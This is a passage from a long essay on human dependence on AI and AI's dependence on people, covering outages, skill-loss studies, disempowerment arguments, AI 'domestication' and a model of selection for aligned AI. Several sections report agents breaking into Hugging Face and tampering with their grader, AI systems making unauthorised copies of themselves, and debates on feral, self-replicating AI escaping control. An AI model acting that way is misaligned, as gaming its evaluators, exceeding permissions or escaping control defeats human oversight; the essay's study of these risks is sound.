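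Outages offer limited evidence of what happens when people lose access to AI. In June 2025 a fault left many users without ChatGPT for more than ten hours. In November 2025 a fault at Cloudflare, which handles traffic for a large share of the world's websites, blocked ChatGPT, X and many other services for several hours. Cloudflare's software crashed when it read an oversized data file for a machine-learning model that tells human visitors from automated ones. A fault in an AI component that few people had heard of therefore took down websites that had no other connection with AI. Most users waited for service to return, and the outages were too short to show whether anyone had lost the ability to work without AI.

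A company can also pause training, which delays its next model, without stopping anyone from using its current ones. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026) describes a two-week pause in some training of its latest models after its agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face. In September OpenAI announced a wider pause, which Press Trust of India (September 2026) quotes as covering training, evaluation and "inference with tool-use (defined broadly)" for its most capable models. Inference means running a model after training, so this pause came closer to interrupting something people use. But the Associated Press (September 2026) reported it as a pause in training the latest models, far short of a shutdown of ChatGPT, so neither pause tested how people would cope without AI.

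### How fertilizer made people dependent

Synthetic fertilizer shows how people can come to depend on a technology without their bodies changing. Plants need nitrogen in a form they can absorb. Before the twentieth century, farmers got it mainly from manure, crops such as beans and clover, and deposits in South America. Fritz Haber then found a way to make ammonia from nitrogen in the air, and Carl Bosch turned it into an industrial process that began production in 1913. Farmers could grow far more food on the same land, and the population grew to match.

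In *How a century of ammonia synthesis changed the world* (2008), Jan Willem Erisman and colleagues calculated that a hectare of arable land supported 1.9 people in 1908 and 4.3 in 2008, and attributed most of the increase to nitrogen from ammonia factories. They estimated that this nitrogen fed about 48 per cent of the people alive in 2008. The environmental scientist Vaclav Smil had earlier put the share at about 40 per cent.

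Newer estimates measure slightly different things. Pietro Barbieri and colleagues calculated in 2021 that if all the world's farms became organic, and so gave up synthetic nitrogen, food production would fall by 36 per cent. Lorenzo Rosa and Paolo Gabrielli estimated in 2023 that about 1.8 billion people eat food grown with imported fertilizer, or with fertilizer made from imported natural gas. This last figure is especially relevant to AI because a country that rents its AI from abroad could lose access to it in a trade dispute while the rest of the world kept using it.

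These figures don't estimate how many people would die. Livestock eat more than a third of the calories that the world's crops provide, so people could make up part of the loss by eating fewer animals, as well as by wasting less food and planting more beans. But these changes take time. In 2021 Sri Lanka's government banned imports of synthetic fertilizer with almost no preparation. Rice harvests fell by at least a fifth, the country had to import rice, and the government abandoned most of the ban within about seven months. Sri Lanka could recover much more easily than a world that had lost its fertilizer factories, because its farmers still knew how to grow rice and fertilizer was still for sale abroad.

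AI is unlikely to create dependence in quite the same way as fertilizer did. The world's population grew fourfold after fertilizer was introduced, but the United Nations expects it to peak in the 2080s at about 10.3 billion, a quarter above today's figure. If people come to depend on AI to produce food, it will more likely be because they have given up other ways of doing so.

### Stocks and retraining time

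The number of people who would die after such a loss depends on how fast the survivors could replace the AI's work. In an example with invented numbers, AI runs the farms, mills and lorries that feed a region of 100 million people. If the AI stopped, the workers and equipment that could manage without it would at first feed 40 million. Retraining and repairs would raise this steadily to 100 million over 24 months. The region also has 400 million monthly rations in storage, enough to feed everyone for four months. Relative to population, this is roughly equal to the world's present grain stocks.

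The shortfall starts at 60 million rations a month. After eight months, production has recovered enough to feed 60 million people, and the shortfall has fallen to 40 million. It averages 50 million a month over that period, which uses up all 400 million stored rations. At that point, 40 million people have no food, although the region is a third of the way through its recovery.

The table changes one number at a time.

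| Change (all figures invented) | Fed without AI at first | Stocks | Time to recover | Without food when stocks run out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original case | 40 million | 4 months | 24 months | 40 million |
| No stocks | 40 million | None | 24 months | 60 million |
| Double the stocks | 40 million | 8 months | 24 months | Nobody |
| Faster retraining | 40 million | 4 months | 12 months | Nobody |
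| More work kept free of AI | 70 million | 4 months | 24 months | Nobody |

Stocks must cover half the initial shortfall multiplied by the recovery time. In the original case this is ½ × 60 × 24, or 720 million rations, and the region has only 400 million. It could close the gap by storing more, training people faster or keeping more farms that work without AI.

The region could also ration its food. If everyone ate 80 per cent of a normal ration from the first day, the shortfall would start at 40 million and disappear after 16 months, when production reached 80 million. The region would use only ½ × 40 × 16, or 320 million stored rations, and everyone could survive. But people would have to realise at once that the AI would not be working again soon. If they treated the failure as an ordinary outage and ate normally for the first few months, they might use up the food they needed to survive.

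The example ignores that people do not share food perfectly, that hungry workers learn slowly, and that a region can import food unless its neighbours have lost the same AI. If the failure is worldwide, these omissions mostly make the example too optimistic.

### Do people lose skills when they use AI?

Retraining takes longer if people have lost a skill than if they have only stopped using it. Some of the most direct evidence about skill loss comes from medicine. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of how AI affects doctors' reasoning, found only one study that directly measured a loss of skill after doctors had used AI. That study, published in 2025 by Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues, examined colonoscopy, in which a doctor passes a camera through the bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI software can mark possible growths on the screen.

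Four Polish centres introduced AI software for colonoscopy at the end of 2021. According to The Hospitalist, they then randomly assigned colonoscopies to be done with or without it. Budzyń and colleagues used the records to compare colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the software's introduction with those done without it in the three months after. The 19 doctors, all experienced, found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 patients (28.4 per cent) before and 145 of 648 (22.4 per cent) after. At the later rate, about one patient in 17 left with an undetected adenoma that the doctors would previously have found. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the fall runs from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, so the true effect could be small.

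The centres assigned patients at random only after the software arrived, so the patients in the two periods may have differed, and the season may also have mattered. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, who studies clinical AI at Queen Mary University of London, warned against blaming AI alone. Workload is another possible cause, since the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 in the first three months to 1,382 in the second, counting those with AI, and tired or hurried doctors miss more. Even with AI, doctors found adenomas in only about 25 per cent of patients, a lower rate than before the software arrived. Trials generally find that AI raises detection, so something other than lost skill had probably changed too.

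The fall was larger at centres that started with higher detection rates, although the researchers had expected experienced doctors to be less affected. This makes the result harder to dismiss, but the larger fall could also be a statistical effect, since centres with unusually high rates in one period tend to have more ordinary rates in the next by chance alone.

Findings from other studies of colonoscopy are mixed. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, report that doctors who trained with AI later did better unassisted colonoscopies than those who trained without it. They studied only six doctors, so differences in talent could explain the result. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* notes that recent studies of everyday practice cast doubt on whether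 the software improves detection as much as the trials suggested, and that there is still little evidence about how it affects skill over time.

Experiments outside medicine are better at isolating the effect of AI, though most cover much shorter periods. Hamsa Bastani and colleagues gave nearly a thousand Turkish high-school students different kinds of help with maths practice. Students who could use an ordinary chatbot did 48 per cent better in practice than those with only their books, but 17 per cent worse in an exam taken without the chatbot. Students who used a version that gave hints from their teachers instead of answers did even better in practice and about as well as the book group in the exam.

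In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin asked 52 mostly junior programmers to learn an unfamiliar software library, and let half of them use an AI assistant. In a test afterwards, those who had used the assistant scored 50 per cent on average and the others 67 per cent. The AI users did not finish the task significantly faster. Among them, those who asked the assistant to explain things scored better than those who had it write the code.

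Grace Liu, Brian Christian and colleagues (2026) tested persistence as well as skill in randomised experiments with 1,222 people. After about ten minutes of AI help with tasks such as maths and reading comprehension, people did worse without the help and were more likely to give up. Giving up sooner may be sensible as long as help is available, as it may have been for the dogs that gave up on a puzzle box sooner than wolves did. Ten minutes of help cannot have destroyed anyone's ability to do maths, and nobody has shown that the effect lasts.

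For a whole society, skills that people never learn are a greater danger than skills that fade. A doctor who has done thousands of colonoscopies could probably regain lost skill with practice, but one who has never worked without AI would have to learn from the beginning. If careers last 40 years and new entrants stop learning a skill, a quarter of the people who have it will retire within ten years and half within twenty, so society could lose the skill quickly even if no one forgot it.

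### Enfeeblement

In *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, Critch and Krueger use "enfeeblement" to mean people becoming physically or mentally weaker as a result of help or interference from AI systems. They suggest that this could happen if machines did most or all human work. Their main concern is that people or institutions that had become worse at making decisions might mismanage the dangerous technologies each generation inherits from the last. Enfeeblement could therefore lead to a disaster even if the AI systems that caused it kept working perfectly.

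To catch the problem early, they recommend agreed measures of physical health and of abilities such as attention span, numeracy, literacy, working memory and dealing with other people. They note that most research on how media and the internet affect health is observational, which makes it hard to tell cause from effect. Randomised experiments like those on students and programmers avoid this problem, but measure particular tasks over minutes or weeks. A gradual decline in judgement across a population would be harder to detect, and harder still to attribute to AI, because schooling, age and other technologies change at the same time.

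A decline in one skill also doesn't prove enfeeblement. Few people today can shoe a horse or use a slide rule, and most have learned something more useful instead. Doctors who spend less effort spotting growths might spend more deciding how to treat them. Critch and Krueger's measures are broad enough to allow for this, since a person who swapped one skill for another should still have good attention and memory.

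### When the economy no longer needs people

Critch and Krueger define economic displacement as a situation in which most people have no power to bid for the preservation of the human species, because AI systems have mostly taken over their economic role. This is more extreme than widespread unemployment. They imagine idealistic people setting up companies that run without humans, perhaps to make finance or supply chains more transparent. Similar companies later take over mining, oil drilling and forestry and supply the others with raw materials. If such companies could sustain and expand an economy on their own, people would have nothing to offer in exchange for better treatment. The machine economy as a whole might then be what Critch and Krueger call prepotent, meaning that it would transform the Earth and could not be stopped, even though nobody had decided to build it.

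*Why the future doesn't need us* (Joy, 2000) quotes an earlier version of this argument by the roboticist Hans Moravec. Moravec wrote that in a completely free market, robot industries would compete for matter, energy and space until people could no longer afford to live. He compared this with northern mammals displacing the marsupials of South America after a land bridge joined the Americas. The precedent is doubtful, because palaeontologists now think several of the southern predators had declined before their northern rivals arrived. Moravec also thought taxes on robot industries could support people in comfort for a long time, so his argument is about what happens once governments stop collecting or sharing those taxes.

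As a remedy, Critch and Krueger propose developing ways to coordinate that keep people, and AI systems that serve them, economically relevant. This would preserve people's bargaining power, but someone would have to pay for it if machines did the same work for less.

Krueger returned to the subject five years later with Jan Kulveit and four others in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). They argue that people could lose control of their societies even if no AI system ever tried to take it. They start with the reasons institutions serve people.

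1. Companies need workers and customers, governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and ideas spread only if people repeat them. These needs give institutions a reason to respond to what people want.
2. AI becomes able to do the work, collect the information, enforce the laws and produce the culture more cheaply than people can.
3. Organisations that replace people outcompete those that do not.
4. Institutions then need people less, so they respond to them less. People may still vote and shop, but they have less behind their votes and less to spend.
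5. Losses in one area cause losses in another. Wealthy AI-run companies can influence laws and public opinion, for example, and governments that live on taxes from those companies have a reason to protect them.
6. Eventually people can no longer reverse the process, even if most of them want to.

States that live on oil revenue are the paper's best precedent for the fourth step. A government that does not need its citizens' taxes can more easily ignore them, and many oil states are undemocratic. But Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one, while saving much of the revenue for its citizens. Dependence on citizens is therefore one reason governments respond to them, and strong institutions can make up for the loss of that dependence, at least for a few decades and in a country where people still do most of the work.

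Critics mostly dispute the sixth step. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, doubted the argument when the paper appeared because he thought people with trustworthy AI systems could use them to protect their own interests. An AI adviser more capable than any human politician could warn its owner that a proposed law would leave ordinary people powerless, and help stop the law. If he is right, disempowerment would happen mainly because developers had failed to make AI trustworthy, which is a more familiar problem.

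I think this objection is strong when people would lose influence through carelessness or ignorance, but weaker when they would lose it through competition. An adviser might correctly tell a factory owner that everyone would be worse off if every factory replaced its workers, and also that the owner's factory will go bankrupt unless it replaces its own. Good advice helps here only if people can use it to reach and enforce an agreement. Advisers might help with that too, but poorer people may have worse advisers or none.

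Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) argue in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that handing decisions to AI is not in itself disempowerment, because people may keep the right to decide, the means to replace the system and institutions that can change the arrangement. They hold that disempowerment becomes permanent only if people also lose every realistic way of restoring their influence. By that standard, the use of AI in companies and governments today is evidence for the early steps of Kulveit and colleagues' argument but very little evidence for the last step.

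### Why switching off could "amount to suicide"

Writers on AI sometimes say that people may become so dependent on machines that turning them off would "amount to suicide". The phrase comes from Theodore Kaczynski, the American terrorist known as the Unabomber, whose bombs killed three people and injured many more. The Washington Post (1995) printed his long essay against industrial society before he was identified. Ray Kurzweil quoted the passage containing the phrase in *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, where Bill Joy read it before learning who had written it. Joy calls Kaczynski's actions murderous and criminally insane, and one of the bombs gravely injured Joy's friend, the computer scientist David Gelernter. But Joy saw some merit in the passage's reasoning and felt he had to confront it.

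In the scenario the passage describes, people let machines make more decisions because those decisions bring better results. As society becomes more complicated, the decisions needed to keep it running become too complex for people to make well. The machines are then in effective control, since nobody could run society without them. The passage does not assume that people would deliberately hand over power or that machines would seize it.

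In the essay, people might also be "reduced to the status of domestic animals" in a different scenario, where a small elite keeps control of the machines. The elite no longer needs other people's work but looks after them out of kindness, with treatment for anyone who is dissatisfied. The caretakers in this scenario are humans, so the phrase does not support the idea of people as pets of AI.

Butler had made a similar point more than a century earlier in *Erewhon*, which imagines people losing every machine at once, including knives, levers and clothes, along with all knowledge of how to make them. They would die out within six weeks, he wrote, apart from a few miserable survivors, who would become worse than monkeys within a year or two. His fictional author concludes that people cannot destroy all machines, but should destroy as many as they can do without. This advice is practical because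 it treats dependence as a matter of degree. Losing every tool would kill nearly everyone, losing synthetic fertilizer might kill billions, and losing today's chatbots would mainly inconvenience people.

Kaczynski's argument requires that people become unable to run society well enough to survive, not just worse at it than the machines. A country that went back to human managers might have slower trains and more expensive food but still feed everyone. "Suicide" would be accurate only if human decisions were so much worse, or human managers so scarce, that food or electricity supplies failed before people could learn to manage them. As in the invented region, whether that happens depends more on stocks and retraining time than on how complicated the machines' decisions have become.

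People could replace AI systems one at a time and keep the rest running, rather than switch them all off at once. This would work as long as the AI systems allowed it and no single fault disabled many of them at once, which could happen if they shared a model.

### Could people evolve to need AI?

In *How Might Artificial Intelligence Influence Human Evolution?* (2024), the evolutionary biologist Rob Brooks considers the slowest route to dependence. AI in dating apps already affects who meets whom, and virtual companions may take up time that people would have spent with partners and friends. Any inherited trait that made people more likely to have children under these conditions would become more common. Brooks also suggests that computers could reduce the advantage of a large brain by taking over memory and calculation. Smaller brains might then evolve, because babies with large heads are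 harder to deliver. The reduced advantage of a large brain would be an example of relaxed selection, the process that let silkmoths lose their flight.

All of this is speculation about the future, and Brooks expects changes in culture to affect people's lives far more than changes in their genes. The past is also uncertain, since some anthropologists believe human brains have shrunk in the last few thousand years, while others have reanalysed the skulls and found no such trend.

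By a rough calculation, selection by AI would change human traits slowly. Breeders predict how much a trait will change in one generation by multiplying its heritability (the share of variation due to genes) by the difference between the parents' average and the population's. If the heritability is 0.3 and the parents differ from the average by 0.1 standard deviations, the trait changes by 0.03 standard deviations per generation. A change of one standard deviation would then take about 33 generations, or more than 800 years, and AI would have to favour the same trait throughout.

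Paul Rainey and Michael Hochberg (2025) ask whether humans and AI could together become a single "evolutionary individual", a unit that natural selection acts on as a whole. This has happened several times in the history of life. For example, bacteria that lived inside other cells became mitochondria, which now supply those cells with energy and cannot live outside them. *Between Cooperation and Convergence* (2025), a statement about their article from the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology, suggests that humans might similarly provide reproduction and energy while AI handled information. It calls the idea "still speculative" but lists growing dependence among the mechanisms already visible, since people who rely on AI for memory and decisions may find it harder to manage without it.

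Dependence alone would not make humans and AI one individual. Rainey (2026), in *Autogenic transitions in individuality*, explains that the combination itself would have to reproduce and pass on its traits. People have long depended on language, and it influences who thrives, but language and its speakers have not become a new organism. Rainey distinguishes three routes by which AI might go further than language has.

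- AI systems persist and influence human evolution without reproducing. He thinks today's language models broadly fit this description, since companies retrain and update them but they do not have offspring.
- AI systems copy themselves, vary and evolve, and some of them form partnerships with humans that benefit both. These partnerships would need ways to settle conflicts, as partnerships between organisms do.
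- Children inherit AI as part of how they develop, so that parents pass on a human and an AI together.

Only the second and third would produce a new individual. Under the first, humans remain the part that evolves. Rainey does describe a borderline case, in which institutions let people have children only in conjunction with a particular AI system. That would be domestication in the sense of controlled reproduction.

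Hochberg says that such a transition need not be threatening, because earlier ones also involved a loss of autonomy and led to more complex and stable forms of life. Stability benefits the combined organism, but it is weak evidence that life is good for the parts. Mitochondria, for example, are numerous but kept only a few dozen of their genes, and a person might reasonably object to a similar loss of autonomy even if the arrangement lasted a billion years.

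### Keeping the means to go back

Unlike silkworms, people can notice that they are becoming dependent and act to reduce it. The US Navy had largely stopped teaching officers to navigate by the stars because satellites were more accurate. In 2015 the Naval Academy began teaching it again, partly because an enemy could jam or destroy the satellites. The old method still worked, and teaching it required only a small number of instructors and sextants.

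Airlines have used automation for longer. In a 2014 study, Stephen Casner and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator and gradually took away the automatic systems. The pilots could still handle the controls and read the instruments well, even if they had practised little. They had more trouble keeping track of where they were and deciding what to do next, particularly if their minds had wandered during automated flight. In 2013, the US Federal Aviation Administration had urged airlines to have pilots fly by hand more often. People may therefore keep practising the most visible part of a skill while losing the judgement that goes with it.

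Doctors are beginning to respond too. *Learning and deskilling effects* reports that the European Society of Gastrointestinal Endoscopy has published a curriculum for using AI safely. A curriculum can preserve skills only if hospitals give doctors time to practise without the software. If AI finds more growths, doctors practising without it will miss more, and a patient could fairly ask why the doctor had switched it off. A hospital could avoid this by having the doctor search first and then showing what the software found.

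Competition makes such precautions harder. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a delivery company spends 2 per cent of its revenue on keeping enough staff who can work without AI, and earns a profit of 5 per cent after that cost. Suppose also that its AI fails badly once in 30 years on average, and that an unprepared company then loses a full year's revenue. The average loss is about 3.3 per cent of revenue a year, so the backup staff are worth the cost. But a rival without them earns 7 per cent in every year without a failure, and could use the extra profit to undercut the careful company, or buy it, long before a failure came. If the failure hit every company at once, governments might also rescue the unprepared ones.

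A law can remove this disadvantage by making every competitor pay for backups. The European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied to banks and insurers since January 2025, requires them to test how well they withstand computer failures and to plan how they would leave any technology supplier that an important function depends on. Foreign competitors may still avoid the cost, so a country could face pressure to relax its rules, just as a company would face pressure to drop its backup.

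There is little evidence that firms are keeping the ability to work without AI, because surveys usually cover whether they use it and how much they gain. A plan for replacing one supplier offers only partial protection. It lets a bank switch to another company's AI, but if every supplier sells AI and the staff who once did the work have retired, the bank has no way to do the work without AI.

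## AI systems as the domesticated party

AI systems depend on people for nearly everything. Workers build their chips, run the power stations that supply them and replace failed hardware, and companies decide which models to train, copy and retire. AI is therefore much closer to being domesticated now than people are. If the comparison holds, developers might select for AI systems that are as safe as most dogs, and AI's need for people might protect people, as Butler hoped.

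### What AI needs from people

If all humans vanished, most data centres would probably stop within days or weeks, as power stations shut down or ran out of fuel. A few with their own solar panels might run longer, until their chips or cooling systems failed, because no factory would be making replacements. Models stored on disks would last for years, like seeds, but nobody would be there to restart them.

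AI systems are therefore dependent in the same sense as broiler chickens, and would be even if nobody controlled them. An AI system that escaped its developer's control by copying itself onto strangers' computers would still need the owners of those computers to pay for electricity, and other people to generate it.

### Developers as breeders

In *The Selfish Machine?*, the philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich compare AI development with dog breeding. Their test of domestication is whether humans control reproduction. House cats only partly pass, because most choose their own mates. AI systems pass easily. GPT-5 exists because OpenAI's staff decided to build a successor to GPT-4 and chose what it should be like, not because GPT-4 competed with other models in the wild.

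Whoever controls reproduction also decides which traits spread. The biologist Richard Lewontin set out three conditions for natural selection: individuals differ, the differences affect how many offspring they leave, and the offspring inherit them. Wolves and dogs both meet these conditions, but a wolf that takes food from its rivals may leave more pups, whereas people often kill a dog that bites them or stop it from breeding. Boudry and Friederich conclude that selection need not make AI selfish as long as developers, customers and regulators prefer obedient systems.

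They do not claim that a domesticated AI would be safe. People have bred some dogs to fight, and an army could select AI systems for how well they kill. In an essay for the website Human Progress, Boudry adds that breeding has never fully removed an animal's drive to survive. After thousands of years of domestication, sheep and pigs still resist being slaughtered. He thinks developers should aim for systems without that drive. AI has no wild ancestor to inherit one from, though it might learn something similar by imitating people, as Russell fears.

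Developers can design a change, copy an idea from a competitor or replace the whole system, which gives them more power than breeders, who have to wait for a useful mutation. But developers understand little about how their models work internally. Boudry and Friederich compare them with breeders before modern genetics, who selected plants successfully without knowing how inheritance worked, and sometimes produced poisonous potatoes by accident. Unlike a poisonous potato, though, an AI system could harm people who never use it and could behave differently when someone is testing it.

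### Competition between developers

Dan Hendrycks, of the Center for AI Safety, makes the opposing case in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023). He argues that companies and armed forces will adopt whichever AI systems help them beat their rivals, and that those systems will tend to take over human roles, deceive people and gain power. An organisation that refuses to use them may lose to one that accepts them, so this can happen even if nobody wants selfish AI.

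Hendrycks uses "selfish" in an unusual way. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which draws heavily on his argument, applies the word to any trait that expands AI's influence at the expense of humans. In this sense, a system is selfish if it does a job well enough to put many people out of work, even if it has no concept of humans, or if it helps engineers build a more intelligent successor that people understand less well. Boudry and Friederich use the word in a sense closer to the everyday one. They call an AI agent selfish if its own survival is one of its goals, regardless of what its designers want.

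The two sides therefore disagree less than they seem to. Dog breeding is a good reason to doubt that ordinary market competition will give AI a drive to survive, but not to dismiss Hendrycks's concern about influence. An obedient system that replaces a company's staff may spread because it does what the company wants. The company is the breeder, and the staff have no say in what it selects. Similarly, breeders selected bulldogs for the faces they wanted, and the dogs came to need caesareans.

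Competition can also make a technology safer. Boudry and Friederich give the example of airlines, which lose passengers if they seem dangerous. Pan Am's security failures before the 1988 Lockerbie bombing contributed to its bankruptcy. Nuclear power also became safer over the decades, despite early predictions that competition would erode standards. But a plane crash is obvious and kills the airline's own customers, and engineers know the main ways a reactor can fail. Many of the harms Hendrycks describes would develop slowly or fall on people who never bought the product. Boudry and Friederich acknowledge that AI has many more uses than a reactor and is harder to understand, so it may also be harder to regulate.

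### When selection escapes the breeder

Boudry and Friederich agree that AI would become dangerous if it "went feral" and its copies competed for computing power. Viktor Müller, Luc Steels and Eörs Szathmáry think this could happen soon. In the abstract of their 2026 paper, reproduced in The Living Library's *Evolvable AI*, they distinguish evolution in a breeder scenario, where people set the criteria and control reproduction, from evolution in an ecosystem scenario, where selection arises from an open environment without anyone choosing what succeeds.

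Researchers have already run small ecosystem experiments inside closed computer systems. In one, called Tierra, short programs copied themselves and competed for memory and processing time. Some evolved into parasites that exploited other programs, and others then evolved to exploit those parasites, although nobody had selected for either behavior.

The Darwin Gödel Machine, a newer system, is harder to classify. It picks a coding program from an archive, uses a language model to write a modified version, and tests whether the new version is better at programming. Müller and his co-authors see this as a step towards an ecosystem. Boudry replies in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* that people chose the programming tests and so are still the breeders. He made the same argument for a wider audience in *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (Quillette, May 2026).

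Boudry is right about who sets the tests, but what the tests select for also matters. Müller and his co-authors object that farmers breed animals for traits such as milk or fur, which do not make the animals harder to control. Developers select AI for mental ability, and superior mental ability lets people control animals. Boudry answers that chess computers have become far better than any human player without becoming harder to control. But a chess program can only choose moves on a board, so no improvement at chess could help it escape. An agent that writes software and uses the internet can use its improved skills in more ways.

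The two sides also disagree about what happens when there is no single breeder. When a developer publishes a model's internal numbers, making it an open-weights model, anyone can download and modify it. Müller and his co-authors think this is more like ecology than farming, because some users will select for attention-grabbing content or for skill at attacking computers. Boudry replies that dogs and crops also had thousands of independent breeders, who produced many different kinds rather than one dangerous kind. His reply is reassuring about traits on which users disagree, but nearly all users want AI that is more capable and persistent, so selection by many breeders would still favor those traits.

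Even careful breeding of AI systems can go wrong. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), in *Reply to Boudry*, point out that developers will have to judge complex systems by their behaviour, which makes rare failures hard to find. For example, if a system did something disastrous in one task out of every 100,000, a developer who tested it on 10,000 tasks would have about a 10 per cent chance of seeing a failure. Over ten million customer tasks, the system would fail about 100 times.

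The reply also cites experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit instruction, and others in which they made unauthorised copies by exploiting weaknesses in the computers they reached. Müller and colleagues accept that evolution did not produce this ability, but argue that the ability could allow uncontrolled evolution to begin. Selection would also require the copies to differ in ways that they pass on to their own copies.

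Once such evolution had begun, attempts to stop it might make it worse. If defenders deleted 99.9 per cent of a million rogue copies, 1,000 would remain. If those had survived because of a heritable trait, the next million would be harder to delete. Bacteria become resistant to antibiotics in the same way. Boudry thinks some AI systems will probably go feral eventually, by accident or because someone releases them. He expects obedient AI systems to hunt the feral ones in a long contest like the one between antivirus software and computer viruses.

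That precedent is weaker than it looks, because most computer viruses have no source of variation and so do not evolve by themselves, as Boudry himself notes in a paper with Friederich. His remedy would also leave people dependent on the obedient systems, as gorillas depend on rangers.

Steels and his co-authors want people to prevent this situation. In a statement from the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, they call for central human control over AI reproduction that is "absolute and complete". That would be hard to achieve for models that people have already downloaded. Rana and Singh (2026) argue in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds* that regulators cannot enforce the line between breeding and an ecosystem until someone defines it in measurable terms. They propose assessing whether the whole system around a model could evolve, as well as what the model itself can do.

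### The intrusion into Hugging Face

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 while the company was testing their abilities. According to *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026), about 700 of roughly 1,200 agents took part. Much of the agents' activity was aimed at understanding, fooling or tampering with the system that graded them.

The agents' behaviour is evidence against the more reassuring version of the breeding comparison. OpenAI controlled which models it trained and had strong reasons to select against such behaviour, yet the agents still acted well outside what they were permitted to do. Their interest in the grading system suggests that they were pursuing good scores, as might happen if a breeder rewarded scores too heavily, so the behaviour is not clear evidence of a drive to survive.

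The agents ran on computers that people had built and were still powering and maintaining, so the intrusion does not show that AI systems can operate without human support. Similarly, a dog that breaks into a neighbour's kitchen has briefly escaped its owner's control, but it still relies on food that people provide. To become independent, AI systems would have to run power stations, make chips and repair machines, which is much harder than breaking into a computer.

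### A model of mutual dependence

If AI systems remain dependent on people, selection might favour those that treat people well. Andrew Lo and Chaoyi Zhao, of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, built a mathematical model to find out when it would. Their draft paper, dated 18 November 2026, has not been peer reviewed. They disclose using AI tools to derive several of the mathematical results, which makes independent checking more important.

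The simplest version of the model works as follows.

1. AI systems belong to lineages, such as a family of models from one developer. A lineage consists of many instances that share the same inherited behaviour.
2. Each instance is either aligned or self-directed. An aligned instance spends a fraction *c* of its resources on helping people, while a self-directed one spends everything on making more copies of itself. In normal times, helping therefore slows a lineage's growth.
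3. In each cycle of training and release, there is a probability *p* that the whole lineage fails at once, because its instances share the same software or infrastructure.
4. After a failure, people restore some instances. They restore an aligned instance with probability *s* and a self-directed one with probability 1 − *s*. If *s* is 1, people always pick correctly, and if it is ½, they are only guessing.
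5. The lineage may also be able to restore instances without people. *R* is its own capacity to do this divided by the capacity of people.
6. Over many cycles, the lineage with the highest long-run growth rate outnumbers the others.

The model does not require AI systems to understand people or to want their help. Aligned behaviour spreads only if lineages that have more of it grow faster. For that to happen, people have to favour the instances that helped them. If helping people only made them richer and better able to support AI in general, rival lineages that do nothing for people would benefit just as much.

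Helping then works like insurance. Suppose that *c* is 10 per cent, *p* is 2 per cent, people always pick correctly and the lineage cannot restore itself. A lineage with no aligned instances grows fastest until the first shared failure, which destroys it. If every instance is aligned, people can restore all of them after a failure, but the lineage loses 10 per cent in every normal cycle. If a fifth of instances are aligned, the lineage loses only 2 per cent in each normal cycle, but in a failure it keeps a fifth of what the fully aligned lineage keeps. After 50 cycles, including one failure, it is about 13 times as large as the fully aligned lineage.

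### The two thresholds

When people provide only restoration, the share of aligned instances that selection favours is

*p*/*c* − (1 − *p*)(1 − *s*)/(2*s* − 1) − (1 − *p*)*R*/(2*s* − 1),

or zero if this is negative, and one if it is greater than one. The first term is the value of the insurance. The second subtracts the help that people give to self-directed instances by mistake, and the third subtracts what the lineage can do for itself.

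Two thresholds follow. Selection favours some aligned behaviour only if people's accuracy is greater than

*s*ₘᵢₙ = [(1 − *p*)*c*(1 + *R*) + *p*] / [(1 − *p*)*c* + 2*p*].

For a given accuracy, the lineage's own capacity must also be less than

*R*ₘₐₓ = (2*s* − 1)*p* / [(1 − *p*)*c*] − (1 − *s*).

With *p* = 0.02 and *c* = 0.10, (1 − *p*)*c* is 0.098. If the lineage cannot restore itself, the minimum accuracy is (0.098 + 0.02)/(0.098 + 0.04), or about 86 per cent. If people are perfectly accurate, *R* can be at most 0.02/0.098, or about 0.20, so aligned behaviour disappears once the lineage can do about a fifth as much restoration as people can. The table gives the favoured share for several combinations.

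| People's accuracy (*s*) | Lineage's own capacity (*R*) | Favoured share of aligned instances |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 20% |
| 100% | 0.10 | 10% |
| 95% | 0 | 15% |
| 95% | 0.10 | 4% |
| 85% | 0 | None |
| 100% | 0.21 | None |

AI systems' dependence on people can favour helpful behaviour, but even complete dependence won't do so if people are bad at telling which systems helped them.

People can also reward aligned instances in normal times. If the extra reward makes up for what an instance loses by helping, selection favours a fully aligned lineage. In the example, with 95 per cent accuracy, a reward worth about 11 per cent of an instance's normal resources would be enough. This part of the model may describe the present better than restoration does, because customers pay for useful AI every day without waiting for it to break down. But they may be rewarding the wrong behaviour, because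 what they pay for is not always good for people in general.

### How the incentive to help disappears

A lineage can become less dependent by investing in its own repair. Helping people and investing in repair both use resources in normal times to gain protection after a failure, so selection favours whichever gives more protection for the same resources. In Lo and Zhao's model, the favoured share of aligned instances drops suddenly to zero as soon as investing in repair gives more protection than helping people for the same resources.

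Growth can have the same effect without any new technology. If people can restore only a fixed number of instances, each instance gets less help on average as the AI population grows, while its own capacity stays the same. If a lineage's capacity starts at 2 per cent of what people provide, the ratio would pass the 20 per cent limit in the example with perfect accuracy once the AI population had grown slightly more than tenfold.

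People may also stop checking which AI systems have behaved well. Checking takes time and money, but if it encourages good behaviour, everyone benefits, including those who did none of the work. When the benefits are shared equally, people who leave the checking to others do better, and in the model their behaviour gradually spreads until nobody checks. The model leaves out that real societies can solve such problems by taxing everyone to pay for inspectors.

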